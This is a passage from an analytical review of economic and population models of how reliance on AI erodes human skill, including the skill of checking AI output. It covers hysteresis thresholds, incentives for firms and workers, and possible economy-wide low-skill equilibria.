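AI use reinforces itself only if skill erosion outweighs crowding, so $\Gamma$ must be positive. In the main example of Frigerio and colleagues, expert work is worth 1, the skill floor is 0 and $c$ is 0.25. If another 10% of the population starts using AI, unaided work loses 0.10 in value because skills decline, while AI-assisted work loses only 0.025 through crowding. AI becomes relatively more attractive, so more people adopt it. If $c$ were above 1, each new user would make AI less attractive to the next, and the population would settle on a mixture. Random switching keeps moving people back to the less common way of working, which makes the condition slightly stricter and requires $\Gamma$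 to exceed $8m$, or 0.016 in the example.

Now suppose the benefit of AI rises slowly from a low level and later falls again. While nearly everyone is an expert, work done without AI is worth almost 1, so few people use AI. Random switching maintains a minority of users, and their lower skill slightly reduces the average. At a benefit of about 0.925, this is enough to start a self-reinforcing rise in AI use. By the time the benefit falls, people have almost no skill at working without AI, so they keep using it until the benefit is down to about 0.325.

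| Benefit of AI | Jump at | Share using AI | Average skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 0.925 | from about 5% to over 99% | from about 0.95 to below 0.01 |
| Falling | 0.325 | from about 95% to under 1% | from about 0.05 to above 0.99 |

This pattern is called hysteresis. At a benefit of 0.6, which lies between the two jumps, the tipping point is about 53% of people using AI, provided that skills have had time to adjust.

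The simplification behind these numbers makes the loop too wide. People who currently work without AI have usually been practising for a while, so they are more skilled than average, and theirs are the results colleagues see. Frigerio and colleagues capture this with a ratio $\rho$, the rate at which skills change divided by the rate at which people switch between the two ways of working. The erosion part of $\Gamma$ is then $b_h(1-\eta)/(1+\rho)$. When $\rho$ is about 1, the jumps move to 0.96 and 0.79, which agrees well with simulations of 4,000 individuals. The loop disappears when $\rho$ reaches about 2.8. At that point, people keep to one way of working for about four times the half-life of an unpractised skill, or about eight months if the skill halves in two.

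Lock-in through imitation is therefore weak where working habits last, and the population instead splits into people with high skill and people with little. Averages can hide this split. If 40% of people use AI and average skill is 0.6, everyone may have skill close to 0.6, or most people may be near full skill and the rest near none. The divided population may well be safer for overseeing AI, because some people in it can still recognise errors.

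Crowding is plausible for stories, designs and ideas, where originality is valued. It is much less plausible for reviewing contracts or diagnosing software faults, since a correct diagnosis is no less useful for being like another. In such work $c$ would be close to zero, and only the persistence of habits would counteract skill erosion in the model. If crowding does not grow in proportion to AI use, one of the two stable states can also be a mixture of people who use AI and people who don't.

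### Why returning is harder than adopting

*Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) studies a very similar population but leaves out crowding and random switching, so the two thresholds can be found exactly. Expert work is again worth 1 and AI-assisted work is worth $b$. If everyone is an expert and one person tries AI, her colleagues tend to copy her only if $b$ is above 1. This adoption threshold does not depend on how fast people learn or forget.

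A return to unaided work starts with a *holdout*, someone who stops using AI while everyone else continues. She begins with no skill, and after a time $t$ her skill is $1-e^{-\lambda t}$, where $\lambda$ is the speed of relearning. Colleagues may copy her, also starting with no skill, or she may give up and return to AI. Unaided work spreads only if, on average, more than one colleague copies each holdout before she gives up. Lambiotte shows that this happens exactly when a holdout's skill, averaged over the time she holds out, is worth more than $b$.

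To see what this implies, take Lambiotte's illustration in which people reconsider their use of AI about once a week and skills adapt over about five weeks. If payoffs hardly affected whom people copied, a holdout would last two weeks on average, and her average skill would be

$$\frac{\lambda}{\lambda + g} = \frac{0.2}{0.2 + 0.5} \approx 0.29,$$

where $g$ is the weekly rate of giving up. Because the least skilled holdouts give up first, the actual threshold is somewhat higher, at 0.32. If people relearn twice as fast, it is 0.49. So a population of experts would reject AI worth half as much as their own work, but once they had lost their skill, they would return to unaided work only if its benefit fell below 0.32, or below 0.49 with faster relearning. In Lambiotte's simulations of 10,000 AI users and 20 holdouts, the chance of a return disappeared at a benefit between 0.30 and 0.34, as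 the calculation predicts.

The speed of erosion affects neither threshold, because a population of experts has lost no skill and a holdout starts with no skill whether she lost it in a month or over ten years. The speed does affect how easily a population ends up relying on AI when either outcome is possible. Lambiotte also examined a temporary advantage, such as a period of low prices, by raising the benefit from 0.6 to 1.2. These runs included some random switching, because otherwise a population of experts would have no AI user to copy.

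| | Half the erosion speed | Baseline | Double the erosion speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit above which experts adopt AI | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Benefit below which AI users return | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Tipping point at a benefit of 0.6 (share using AI) | 71% | 59% | 48% |
| Length of temporary advantage that locks AI in | 21 weeks | 16 weeks | 13 weeks |

At the baseline speed, none of the 20 simulated populations stayed with AI after its advantage had lasted 15 weeks, and all of them did after 17. The exact numbers depend on the assumed habits. If holdouts persisted for ten weeks on average rather than two, the return threshold would be about 0.67 by the formula above, and a modest fall in the benefit of AI would reverse its adoption.

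Since relearning decides whether people can return, it matters how a skill comes back after a long period without practice. Lambiotte assumes that people learn fastest when they know least. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, assume that learning builds on existing capability. They borrow the idea from bacteria that live inside a host and lose the genes for functions the host provides. In their model, a person with capability $H$ who delegates a share $D$ of her work learns at the rate

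$$\alpha\,(H+\varepsilon)(1-H)(1-D),$$

where $\alpha$ is a learning rate and $\varepsilon$, set at 0.01, allows for a little progress from nothing. Huang and Vishnoi's equation has the same property. If their learner stops delegating, the climb to a skill of 0.5 takes about 80% longer from 0.01 than from 0.1. In Lambiotte's equation, it takes only about 16% longer.

By Park and colleagues' equation, a person would go from nothing to half of full capability in about $4.6/\alpha$ if AI were withdrawn completely. Recovery would be slow at first and speed up as capability returned. Park and colleagues instead estimate that recovery would take on the order of $1/(\alpha\varepsilon)$, or $100/\alpha$, and conclude that people who have lost a capability are almost permanently dependent. The harder problem in their model is that people start delegating again if AI comes back before they have regained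 enough capability.

### Why averages can mislead

Suppose 700 of 1,000 people use AI, and 600 of the 1,000 are experts while the other 400 have no skill. In one population, the experts are all 300 people who work without AI and 300 of the AI users. In another, the experts are 150 of the people who work without AI and 450 of the AI users. AI adoption and average skill are the same in both. At a benefit of 0.6, Lambiotte's simulations imply that the first population will typically give up AI and the second will end with everyone using it.

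This is because people copy the results they can see. In the first population, anyone who looks at a colleague working without AI sees expert work. In the second, half of the people working without AI produce nothing of value. Many of the AI users are experts, but their skill is hidden and fading. It still matters somewhat, because those who return to unaided work bring whatever skill they have kept. Lambiotte estimates that a unit of skill has about three times as much influence when the person who has it works without AI as when they use it.

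The spread of skill matters too, since the least skilled people who work without AI are the first to adopt it. In simulations that began with 70% of people using AI, average skill alone correctly predicted the outcome in 86% of runs, while always guessing the more common outcome was right in 71%. An approximation that tracked the average and spread of skill among both users and non-users was right in 97%. A survey that reported only how many people use AI and how skilled they are on average could therefore miss how close a profession is to tipping.

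Differences between people can also move the tipping point. In the model of Park and colleagues, people delegate more when the AI's capability $K$ exceeds their own and when those around them delegate more. Without random variation, full human capability would remain stable until $K$ reached 1, the level of the best human work. In simulations of individuals with random variation, average human capability was above 0.80 when $K$ was below 0.80, but it was 0.59 at $K = 0.85$ and 0.16 at $K = 0.90$. Some people come to delegate heavily early by chance, which then leads others to delegate more.

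Park and colleagues estimate $K$ by dividing AI systems' scores on four tests of knowledge and programming by the scores of human experts. By this measure, GPT-4 had already reached 0.86 in March 2023. This does not show that a collapse began then, because exam scores don't measure how much of a doctor's or lawyer's work people can hand over to AI. The sharp fall around 0.85 suggests that a real population could tip before AI matches its best members, but it is weaker evidence of where the tipping point lies.

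### What tool design changes

Krakauer (2026), in *Competitive and Complementary Tools*, asks why people who have used a map can often find their way without it, while those who have used satellite navigation often can't. In his model, people use a tool more when it is more available and when their own competence has dropped below a threshold, and their competence then declines through disuse. With a tool that users can fully understand, someone who never learned the task can no longer become competent once availability exceeds about 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1, but a well-trained person stays competent up to about 0.87.

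Prior training protects people only if the tool is *transparent*, which Krakauer defines as the share of its workings that a user can reconstruct. A map shows how places relate to each other, so using it teaches the layout of a city. Satellite navigation gives instructions and hides the calculation behind them. In the equations, transparency limits how much competence practice can build, and if that limit is low enough, even an expert ends up dependent on the tool.

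That assumption is too strong for many tasks. A driver can learn a city by driving around it without knowing how the navigation device works, and someone who reviews a contract written by a language model needs to understand the contract, not the model. Krakauer partly allows for this by classifying language models as building competence when users reconstruct and verify the output, and as reducing it when users simply accept the answer. On this account, the same AI can preserve or destroy people's skill at checking its work, depending on whether the firm really supervises it.

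A natural design goal is to keep users mentally involved while AI helps them. Frigerio and colleagues expect this to weaken lock-in directly, and to eliminate it if users keep enough of their skill, because they treat involvement as raising the level at which skill stops falling. Lambiotte treats it as slowing a fall that still ends at zero, and so expects it to leave the thresholds unchanged and only lengthen the time a population takes to become locked in. If AI users kept half of their skill indefinitely, Frigerio and colleagues' formula would raise Lambiotte's approximate return threshold from 0.29 to 0.64. Judging a tool therefore requires knowing the level at which its users' skill settles after long use, which a study of a few weeks cannot show.

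If AI systems improved by producing more varied work, their spread would barely speed up but would be harder to reverse. More varied work would weaken crowding, which is the main force holding back adoption in the model of Frigerio and colleagues. When they weaken crowding by reducing $c$ from 0.25 to 0.10, the benefit at which people adopt AI hardly changes, from 0.96 to 0.95, but the benefit at which people give it up falls from 0.79 to 0.65.

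### Would the same happen to checking skill?

These models describe unaided skill. In their basic versions, people either do a task themselves or hand it to AI, with no option to check the AI's work. Adding that option would weaken the trap in several ways.

Checking AI's work can remain worthwhile after AI has overtaken people. In the models of Huang and Vishnoi, Frigerio and colleagues, Lambiotte, and Park and colleagues, a state in which nearly everyone keeps full skill is stable only while the best unaided work is better than the AI's, so it is not stable on tasks where AI already outperforms every expert. But a reviewer only has to catch errors harmful enough to justify her time, and she may recognise many of the AI's mistakes even if her overall success rate is lower.

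Checking AI output is also a form of practice. A reviewer who works out why an answer is wrong exercises some of the skill needed to produce a right one, so AI users' skill would probably not fall to zero. It is unclear how much they would keep.

Finally, skilled people may get more out of AI. In the basic population models, everyone who uses AI gets the same payoff, so an expert who adopts it gives up the whole value of her expertise. Lambiotte also tested a version in which skill keeps part of its value in AI-assisted work, with modest crowding and random switching. If skill counts for nothing in AI-assisted work, two stable states exist over a range of benefits 0.24 wide. That range shrinks to 0.14 if skill counts for a fifth of what it does in unaided work, and to 0.05 if it counts for two fifths. This extension matters most for oversight, because a good checker's skill makes AI-assisted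 work better. It suggests that under supervised deployment, this kind of trap would arise in a much narrower range of conditions.

In Huang and Vishnoi's model, an evaluator scores every piece of work, so the learner finds out how good the AI is. This matters most when the AI is usually excellent and occasionally terrible. Their formula weights large errors heavily, so an AI that is perfect nine times out of ten and useless the tenth has an effective skill of 0.68, although its average is 0.90. A learner who sees those errors delegates less, and the high-skill region grows. Without that feedback, people may overestimate the AI, perhaps because it writes fluently, and the low-skill region then grows instead.

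In that extension, the learner's misjudgement matters less as she delegates more, since she sees more of the AI's actual results. When AI is deployed without supervision, there may be nobody who sees those results. People who have lost the ability to recognise errors could go on believing that the AI is better than it is, and they would have little reason to resume checking. Huang and Vishnoi keep the misjudgement fixed as skill declines, so their model leaves out this extra feedback. They find that the high-skill region is larger when learners reduce their reliance quickly once they outperform the AI, but this caution can only help people who notice that they are doing better.

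### What if people look ahead?

The people in these models respond to current results. Huang and Vishnoi's learner reduces today's expected error without considering what delegation will do to her skill. In the population models, an AI user who copies a successful expert does not foresee that she will earn much less than the expert until she has relearned the skill.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a worker with no skill left can earn $b$ with AI, or work without it and earn $1-e^{-\lambda t}$ as her skill returns. If she discounts future income at a rate $r$, going back is worth more to her when

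$$b < \frac{\lambda}{\lambda + r}.$$

This has the same form as the approximate threshold for Lambiotte's holdouts, except that the worker's discount rate replaces the rate of giving up. If her skills return over about five weeks and she discounts the future at 5% a year, she would give up AI if it paid less than 99.5% of what expert work pays, so there would be almost no trap. If her skills returned over about ten years, she would give it up only if it paid less than about 67%.

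When a skill returns quickly with practice, people stay dependent on AI only if they are short-sighted, cannot afford a period of low earnings, or are not free to choose how they work. If the skill takes years to rebuild, even patient people can stay dependent, and they may be right to. In many jobs the employer makes the choice and may weigh the future differently from the worker.

### How much have researchers measured?

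Most of the numbers above are illustrative. Lambiotte did not calibrate the model to data, and the jumps in Frigerio and colleagues' loop come from parameter values they chose to show how it works. They also explain how to estimate $\rho$ from a skill's half-life and records of how long people keep using AI, and Huang and Vishnoi offer a procedure for estimating their parameters.

Park and colleagues went furthest in fitting a model to data, but the fit provides little evidence about tipping points. They set the forgetting rate separately for education, endoscopy, navigation and aviation, using one observed decline in each, so the model was bound to match those declines. They also fitted the capability equation to mathematics scores from 15 countries in the international PISA tests, and it accounted for about 95% of the variation with three parameters. However, they took the level of delegation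 from each country's internet use and left the equation in which falling capability leads people to delegate more out of the fit. Without that equation there is no self-reinforcing loop, so the scores could have followed the same path if there were only one stable state.

In grading the evidence for his own model, Krakauer finds strong support for the claims that unused skills decay and that people offload more when a tool is available and their competence is low. He finds only moderate and indirect support for two stable states, from studies of pilots who rely on automation. He proposes an experiment that would make a tool more available to the same people and then less available again. If there are two stable states, people should remain dependent on the tool even after its availability returns to a level at which they previously coped on their own. The experiment would have to last longer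 than it takes to relearn the skill, because slow recovery looks the same as lock-in until it is complete.

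## Why would a firm let its workers' checking skill decline?

The people in the models above drift into dependence on AI because they respond to today's results. A firm can plan further ahead by estimating how fast skill fades and what the loss will cost, and then limit its use of AI. But even a firm that estimates both correctly may let skill decline, because the gain from AI comes immediately and the loss comes later.

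Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, model this trade-off. A manager decides what share $u$ of a worker's job to give to AI, and the worker's output is

$$(1-u)S + (\alpha + \beta S - \gamma u)\,u.$$

The first term is what she produces without AI, where $S$ is her unaided skill. In the second term, $\alpha$ is the gain from AI that doesn't depend on who uses it, for example when AI fills in a standard report. The part $\beta S$ does depend on expertise, for example when a consultant knows what to ask and which answers to reject. Returns diminish at the rate $\gamma$ because the manager hands over the easiest tasks first. Skill changes at the rate

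$$\frac{dS}{dt} = \kappa\big[\bar S(1-u) - S\big],$$

where $\bar S$ is the worker's maximum skill and $\kappa$ is the speed of both learning and forgetting. A worker who gives half of her job to AI therefore ends up with half of her maximum skill. The model has no separate checking skill, but $\beta$ comes close to measuring supervision. It is high when the result depends on the user's judgement and low when she passes on whatever the AI produces.

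### A loss that the manager chooses

Suppose that $\beta = 1$, so AI adds the same amount to everyone's output. Let skill adjust at a rate of 0.3 a year, let the manager discount the future at $\delta = 0.1$ a year, and set $\bar S$, $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ to 1. The manager's best choice is

$$u = \frac{\alpha - \kappa \bar S/(\delta+\kappa)}{2\gamma} = \frac{1 - 0.75}{2} = 0.125.$$

The worker gives 12.5% of her job to AI, and her skill settles at 0.875. Her output settles at $0.875 + 0.125 - 0.016 \approx 0.984$, which is less than the 1 she would have produced without AI.

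The manager accepts this because output jumps to about 1.11 when AI arrives and takes almost seven years to fall back to 1. At a discount rate of 10%, the whole path is worth 10.16, compared with 10 for never using AI. Caosun and Aral call this outcome a *steady-state loss*. Telling the manager about skill erosion would not prevent the loss, since the calculation already includes the erosion. A manager who did not discount the future would not use the AI.

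With these numbers, the long-run loss occurs only if the AI gain $\alpha$ is between 0.75 and 1.25. Below that range the manager doesn't use AI, and above it AI adds more than the lost skill takes away. The decline is gradual and reversible, and if the firm withdrew the AI, half of the lost skill would return in about 2.3 years. The firm is not locked in, because there is only one stable state. Every worker with the same maximum ends at 0.875, whether she began as a novice or an expert.

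### When someone else bears the loss

Caosun and Aral use the term *augmentation trap* only for cases in which the worker would have been better off over her whole career if AI had never arrived. A worker who chooses her own AI use and values skill only for what it produces cannot fall into this trap, because she could always choose not to use AI. The trap requires that someone whose interests differ from hers decide how much AI she uses.

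A manager who expects to stay for three years might discount the future at 33% a year. In the example above, that manager would give 26% of the job to AI. The worker's skill would fall to 0.74 and her output to 0.93. If the worker discounts at 10%, this path is worth 9.97 to her, slightly less than the 10 she would have had without AI. The worker falls into the trap once the manager's discount rate exceeds 30%.

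That is a steep discount rate for a tiny loss. The trap arises more easily if the worker values her skill for reasons the manager ignores, such as being able to change employers. Even a manager who discounts at 10% then puts her in the trap if her skill is worth more to her outside the job than a sixth of what it produces inside it. These figures count all output as the worker's gain. An employee on a fixed salary would receive little of the early boost and still lose the skill, so she could be worse off sooner.

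Long-term shareholders face a similar problem. A manager can report several good years and move on before anyone needs the skill that workers have lost. Shareholders couldn't detect the loss from output figures, because output rises at first whether or not the deployment pays off permanently.

### When novices and experts end up in different places

When $\beta$ is above 1, skilled workers gain most from AI and use it most. This erodes some of their skill, so they use it less, and everyone ends at the same level. When $\beta$ is below 1, novices gain most. They use AI heavily, practise little and come to need it more, while experts barely use it and continue to improve. If this feedback is strong enough, the two groups diverge permanently.

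The condition is simplest for a manager who looks only at current output. Novices and experts diverge when

$$2\gamma < \alpha < (1-\beta)\bar S.$$

The left-hand inequality means that AI is good enough for a complete novice to hand over her whole job. The right-hand one means that AI helps a fully trained expert so little that she should hand over none of hers.

In Caosun and Aral's example, maximum skill is 5, $\beta$ is 0.3, $\alpha$ is 2.5, $\gamma$ is 1 and skill adjusts at 0.1 a year. A worker with a skill of 1 gives 90% of her job to AI. The remaining practice can sustain a skill of only 0.5, so her skill falls and she relies on AI even more. A worker with a skill of 2.5 gives AI 37.5% of hers, which leaves enough practice to sustain a skill of 3.1, so she improves. Workers who start below the tipping point of 1.67 lose all their skill, and those who start above it reach 5.

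The tipping point of 1.67 applies to a manager who puts no value on future skill, although Caosun and Aral describe the manager as looking ahead and discounting at 10% a year. By their equations, a manager who did look ahead would train even a complete novice, because training her is worth 25 in present value and automating her job is worth only 15. This manager would not use the AI for anyone.

The model can have two stable states even with a far-sighted manager if the AI is better. With $\alpha$ at 4.5, AI alone produces 70% as much as an expert, up from 30%. Automating a novice's job is then worth 35, compared with 25 for training her. Keeping an expert in practice is worth 50, compared with 42.5 for automating her job. So the model has two stable states only if the manager is short-sighted or the AI is much closer to expert level than in the example. Slow learning also makes them more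 likely, since it delays the return on training.

In a supervised deployment, the quality of the result depends on the checker, so $\beta$ should be fairly high and the split less likely. Caosun and Aral point out that $\beta$ can fall without any decision by the manager, because people tend to check a new tool carefully at first and later accept what it produces. A self-correcting deployment could therefore drift into a self-reinforcing one. Their model doesn't include this drift because they hold $\beta$ fixed. They also assume that using AI never builds skill on balance.

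### Why a worker stops checking

A manager who requires checks still depends on workers to carry them out. In the model of Huang and colleagues, the worker decides how much to delegate and how hard to check, and her benefit from a given level of checking effort $s$ is

$$U = f(s)\,d + \text{constant},$$

where $d$ is the share of work she delegates and $f(s)$ is her gain from delegating a task. Because each delegated task brings the same gain, she has no reason to delegate only half of them. If $f$ is positive for some level of effort, she delegates everything, and if it is negative for every level, she delegates nothing. A small change in her abilities that turns $f$ from negative to positive therefore changes how she does all of her work.

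With Huang and colleagues' default values, success is worth 14 more to the worker than failure. She succeeds in 75% of tasks by hand and the AI in 65%. If a task costs her $C$ to do by hand, the gain is

$$f(s) = C - 1.4 - s + 0.35\,(10.5 - C)\,\phi(s).$$

She saves the labour $C$, loses 1.4 because the AI succeeds less often, and spends $s$ on checking. She also gains the value of the errors she catches. The AI is wrong 35% of the time, and she catches a share $\phi(s)$ of those errors. Redoing a failed task is worth 10.5 to her on average, minus the cost of the work.

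Suppose that $C$ is 1. Without checking, $f$ is −0.4, so a worker would rather work by hand. A worker who could catch 40% of the AI's errors at full effort cannot make up the difference by checking, so she does everything herself. A worker who could catch 42% delegates everything, checks at about three quarters of full effort and catches 36%. Her success rate is 74%, slightly below the 75% she would have achieved by hand. She is better off because she saves effort, but with the default values her employer is slightly worse off.

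Poor checkers can switch straight from manual work to unchecked delegation. If someone would catch fewer than about 24% of errors even at full effort, checking isn't worth her time. Once her cost of manual work rises past 1.4, she delegates everything without checking it, and her success rate drops from 75% to 65%. A better AI can cause the same switch. If the AI's success rate rises from 65% to 70%, a poor checker whose cost of manual work is 1 stops working by hand, and her success rate falls to 70%.

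The change from unchecked to checked delegation is smoother because checking effort starts from zero, though it rises quickly with ability. If manual work costs 2, a worker who could catch 25% of errors at full effort doesn't check at all. One who could catch 29% makes 25% of full effort, and one who could catch 37.5% makes 56%.

The sharp jumps in delegation depend partly on the assumption that every delegated task costs the same. When Huang and colleagues add a cost that grows with the square of the share delegated, some workers delegate only part of their work, and delegation changes gradually instead of jumping. Delegation would also change more gradually across a workforce with varied abilities than it would for any one worker.

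Huang and colleagues also show how to estimate the model from data, using one clinician's readings of 38 chest X-ray cases. A reading counted as correct only if it matched expert opinion on all 14 conditions. The clinician got 17 cases right alone and 15 with AI, while the AI alone got 14. With AI, the clinician spent about a third less time per case and caught an estimated 9% of the AI's errors. This fits a worker who accepts slightly worse results to save time, but a difference of two cases could easily be chance.

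### Why rare errors make checking expensive

An employer could try to fix this by paying for results, but that gets more expensive as AI improves. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton School, called this problem the *human-AI contracting paradox* in a 2025 paper. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the school's business journal, a reviewer whose AI is nearly always right has to spend effort checking output that rarely needs correcting, so the pay needed to keep her attentive rises sharply.

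The arithmetic is simple if her pay depends only on whether the final output is correct. Suppose that checking costs her $c$ in effort, that the AI makes errors at a rate $\varepsilon$, and that she catches a share $r$ of them. A bonus $B$ for each correct output makes checking worthwhile to her only if

$$B \ge \frac{c}{\varepsilon r}.$$

If checking costs a worker 2 and catches 80% of errors, the bonus must be at least 25 to make checking worthwhile when the AI errs in 10% of tasks, and 250 when it errs in 1%. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves more generally that if pay depends only on observed accuracy, the cost of sustaining any human effort grows without limit as the AI's accuracy improves.

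Here, unlike in the ordinary case, checking stops while errors are still common enough to matter. If an uncaught error costs the firm 1,000, a check at a 1% error rate prevents losses of 8 on average and takes effort worth only 2 to the worker, so it is worth doing. But she gets the bonus for every correct output, including the 99% that the AI got right without her help, so the firm would have to pay about 250 per task to prevent a loss of 8.

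A firm that already pays more than this per task could turn part of the salary into a bonus at no extra cost. It could also replace the bonus with a fine of 250 for each missed error, which would give her the same incentive and cost her only 0.5 per task on average. But few employees would accept fines many times larger than their pay for the task, and as errors become rarer, the fine or bonus needed eventually exceeds any realistic salary. The paradox is therefore strongest when errors are very rare and very expensive, which is when firms most want a human check.

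An employer can avoid the problem by paying for effort if it can observe that effort. Huang and colleagues find that rewarding visible checking makes more workers check what they delegate. In many jobs, though, an employer can see that a reviewer opened a document but not whether she thought about it.

Knowledge at Wharton lists three ways firms may respond to the paradox: delay or limit the use of AI, rely on it entirely and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable system that keeps people alert. Only the second leaves the AI unsupervised, so the paradox doesn't necessarily lead to low skill. The paradox also weakens if people can predict where the AI will fail. In the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon describes knowing when to let AI take a task as a separate skill from reviewing its output. A radiologist who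 knows which conditions the AI reads badly can concentrate on those, where errors are common enough to make checking worthwhile.

Firms may also redesign the job so that it requires little effort. In the model in *Toward a Bad Job Economy* (2026), AI makes all work easier, but it helps more with satisfactory work than with excellent work. Firms then have to pay more to get people to do more than the minimum, so they may replace well-paid, demanding jobs with badly paid, undemanding ones, even when the demanding jobs create more total value. By the same reasoning, a firm could end up hiring people to approve AI output because people who examine it would be too expensive.

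### A workforce that splits in two

Reduced effort also affects later skill. In *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026), workers move up and down a ladder of skill levels. More effort makes a step up more likely, while forgetting causes steps down at the same rate for everyone. Workers choose effort for its immediate reward, and AI reduces the effort they need to reach a satisfactory result.

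More AI can then lower average output even though it never makes workers at any given skill level less productive. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that unskilled workers produce 1 with or without AI, because AI only replaces their effort. Skilled workers produce 1.5 without AI and 1.95 with it. If, without AI, half the workforce is skilled, average output is 1.25. If AI reduces effort so much that only 16% become skilled, average output falls to 1.15.

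In this basic version, effort falls as skill rises, so workers cluster around a single skill level. Aouad and colleagues then extend the model so that the AI sometimes fails and workers differ in *AI literacy*, the ability to evaluate AI output, which is very close to checking skill. If literacy rises with skill, more skilled workers may put in more effort than less skilled ones, because they respond better when the AI's output is poor. The workforce can then split into a low-skill and a high-skill group with few people in between.

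For example, suppose a ladder has five levels, and the chance of moving up from each level, divided by the chance of moving back down from the next, is 0.4, 0.5, 2 and 2.5, starting from the lowest level. People near the bottom tend to slip back, and those above the middle tend to climb. The formula of Aouad and colleagues gives long-run shares of about 33%, 13%, 7%, 13% and 33% at the five levels.

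This economy has only one stable state, although it looks as if it has two. Workers continue to move between the groups, and the workforce reaches the same split whether everyone starts at the bottom or at the top. The difference may hardly matter to an individual, because someone who starts at the bottom of this ladder takes about 15 years to reach the top if workers lose one level a year on average to forgetting.

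### The rising cost of keeping people in practice

A firm that wants to preserve skill has to keep people involved in work that AI could do alone. *Managing the Human Fallback*, by Singh, Ghosh and Dai, includes a formula for the minimum involvement that prevents skill from falling:

$$h = \frac{\gamma}{\phi\pi + \gamma},$$

where $\pi$ is the chance that the AI fails, $\phi$ is the speed of learning and $\gamma$ is now the speed of erosion. With 0.5 for learning and 0.3 for erosion, values they use in their examples, the firm must involve the worker in 57% of the work if the AI fails 45% of the time. At a failure rate of 10% this rises to 86%, and at 1% to 98%. A better AI provides fewer failures to learn from, so maintaining skill takes more of the work away from it.

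*The Institutional Window* (2026), a follow-up to that model, estimates that radiologists would have to read more than 90% of cases without decisive help from AI to keep their unassisted skill. But the result depends on how much people learn from checking correct output. If confirming a correct answer teaches half as much as diagnosing a failure, the 98% in the example falls to 54%. If it teaches just as much, the firm needs to involve the worker in only 37.5% of the work, however reliable the AI is. Careful supervision might therefore maintain skill at little cost to the firm, but a reviewer who merely approves correct answers would learn very little.

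In the model of Singh and colleagues, a firm whose workers cannot leave invests only in the skill it needs when AI fails. It chooses a target skill level, raises the least skilled workers towards it and lets the skills of more skilled workers decline. One of their examples assumes an AI output of 0.5 and a future failure rate of 35%. The target is then about 0.25, and the firm invests nothing in workers above about 0.29. If the failure rate were 25%, the target would be about 0.02 by their formula, and the firm would not invest in any worker the model covers.

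### When workers can leave

Competition for workers can give a firm a reason to maintain their checking skill. Singh and colleagues assume that rival firms pay the same wage for the same skill, so firms cannot attract people with higher pay, but they can offer jobs that build more valuable skills. A worker who plans to move on has good reason to choose such a job, so a firm may keep her in practice even if it will never need her as a fallback.

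This investment goes mainly to the more skilled among the workers whom AI outperforms. Firms lose little by involving them, because their work is almost as good as the AI's, and each improvement raises their future wages more than it would raise a novice's. Firms lose more by involving novices, so they neglect them, although they would have trained novices first if nobody could leave. Competition could therefore maintain the skills of today's experienced checkers without training novices to replace them.

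Even this protection depends on how strongly workers respond to the chance to build skill. If they care much more about location or colleagues, a firm that invests in skill attracts few additional workers and loses some of those it trains to competitors. Singh and colleagues show that investment then falls below the level a firm would choose if workers could not leave. They also find cases in which one of two identical firms builds skill while the other hires from the pool of trained workers.

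The model is less reassuring about checking skill than about unaided skill because, in the model, the AI fails visibly and the worker knows when to take over. A firm whose AI makes plausible errors may not notice that it needs skilled people, and would then have less reason to keep them. Job applicants may also struggle to tell whether a reviewing job involves real checking.

### Which models have two stable states?

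| Model | What happens in the long run | Two stable states? |
|---|---|---|
| Caosun and Aral, AI helps everyone equally or helps experts more | Skill settles gradually at one level | No |
| Caosun and Aral, AI helps novices much more | Skill rises to its maximum or falls to zero, depending on where it starts | Yes |
| Huang and colleagues | Skill is fixed, and each worker has one best way of working | No, only jumps |
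| Human-AI contracting paradox | Checking becomes more expensive as AI improves | No, a one-sided change |
| Aouad and colleagues | The workforce settles into one distribution, which may have two peaks | No |
| *Managing the Human Fallback* | The model covers only two periods | Not shown, though identical firms can differ |

Most of these models explain why a firm might let skill decline but don't show that it would be unable to recover. Unlike the low-skill outcome in the training game between firms and workers, the decline in these models doesn't depend on a shortage of trained applicants. A single firm can lose skill even if it could hire trained people whenever it wanted.

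Combining the mechanisms could produce lock-in where each alone does not. In the model of Huang and colleagues, when the cost parameter for manual work is 2, a worker who could catch fewer than about 25% of errors at full effort does no checking. If checking ability also faded without practice, she would stay below that level. A colleague who could catch 37.5% at full effort puts in more than half of the maximum effort, and if that were enough practice to maintain her ability, she would keep checking. The same job with the same AI would then have two stable states, one with checking and one without. Whether both exist in practice depends on how quickly checking ability fades and how much practice ordinary checking provides.

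## Can a whole economy settle into low skill?

A firm that has let its workers' skill decline can still hire people trained by other firms, but this stops working once most firms have let skill decline too. Several papers from 2026 examine whether a whole economy could end up in that position. In each, people who use AI reduce the supply of something others need, such as practice for beginners or good data, and do not bear all of the resulting loss.

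### Entry-level work as training

Senior lawyers advise clients only after years of reviewing contracts and looking up precedents. Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics*, model an economy in which everyone learns this way. Firms carry out a range of tasks, ordered from the easiest to automate to the hardest. AI does the tasks up to a cut-off $\tau^*$, and workers do the rest, up to a frontier $f$. Workers' skill grows at the rate

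$$\varphi = \delta\,(f-\tau^*),$$

where $\delta$ is the speed of learning, so people learn faster when AI leaves them more tasks. Once they are skilled enough, they become managers, who stop learning and instead maintain the range of tasks that firms can do. AI therefore affects learning in two opposite ways. It takes over entry-level tasks, but it also helps managers create new ones.

No firm considers how its choices affect learning, because the skill is useful throughout the industry and each firm is too small to change the overall learning rate. For the same reason, a worker can't get more learning by accepting lower pay. This is a strong assumption, because in practice a junior learns mostly from the tasks her own employer gives her, and a firm that competes for staff can offer better ones, as in the model of Singh and colleagues.

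The economy can have two equilibria because learning affects wages. If workers learn quickly, they are reluctant to become managers, because managers stop learning, so firms have to pay managers more. This makes new tasks more expensive to maintain and pushes workers' wages down. Because labour is cheap, firms automate less, which leaves workers with enough tasks to keep learning quickly. If workers learn slowly, managers earn little more than workers, workers' wages are high and firms automate heavily, which leaves workers with few tasks to learn from.

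Afrouzi and colleagues solve a simplified version by hand, in which AI does not help managers and people do not discount the future. Let $a$ be the automation cut-off as a share of the widest range of tasks that managers could maintain. The amount of automation that is compatible with a learning rate $\varphi$ is

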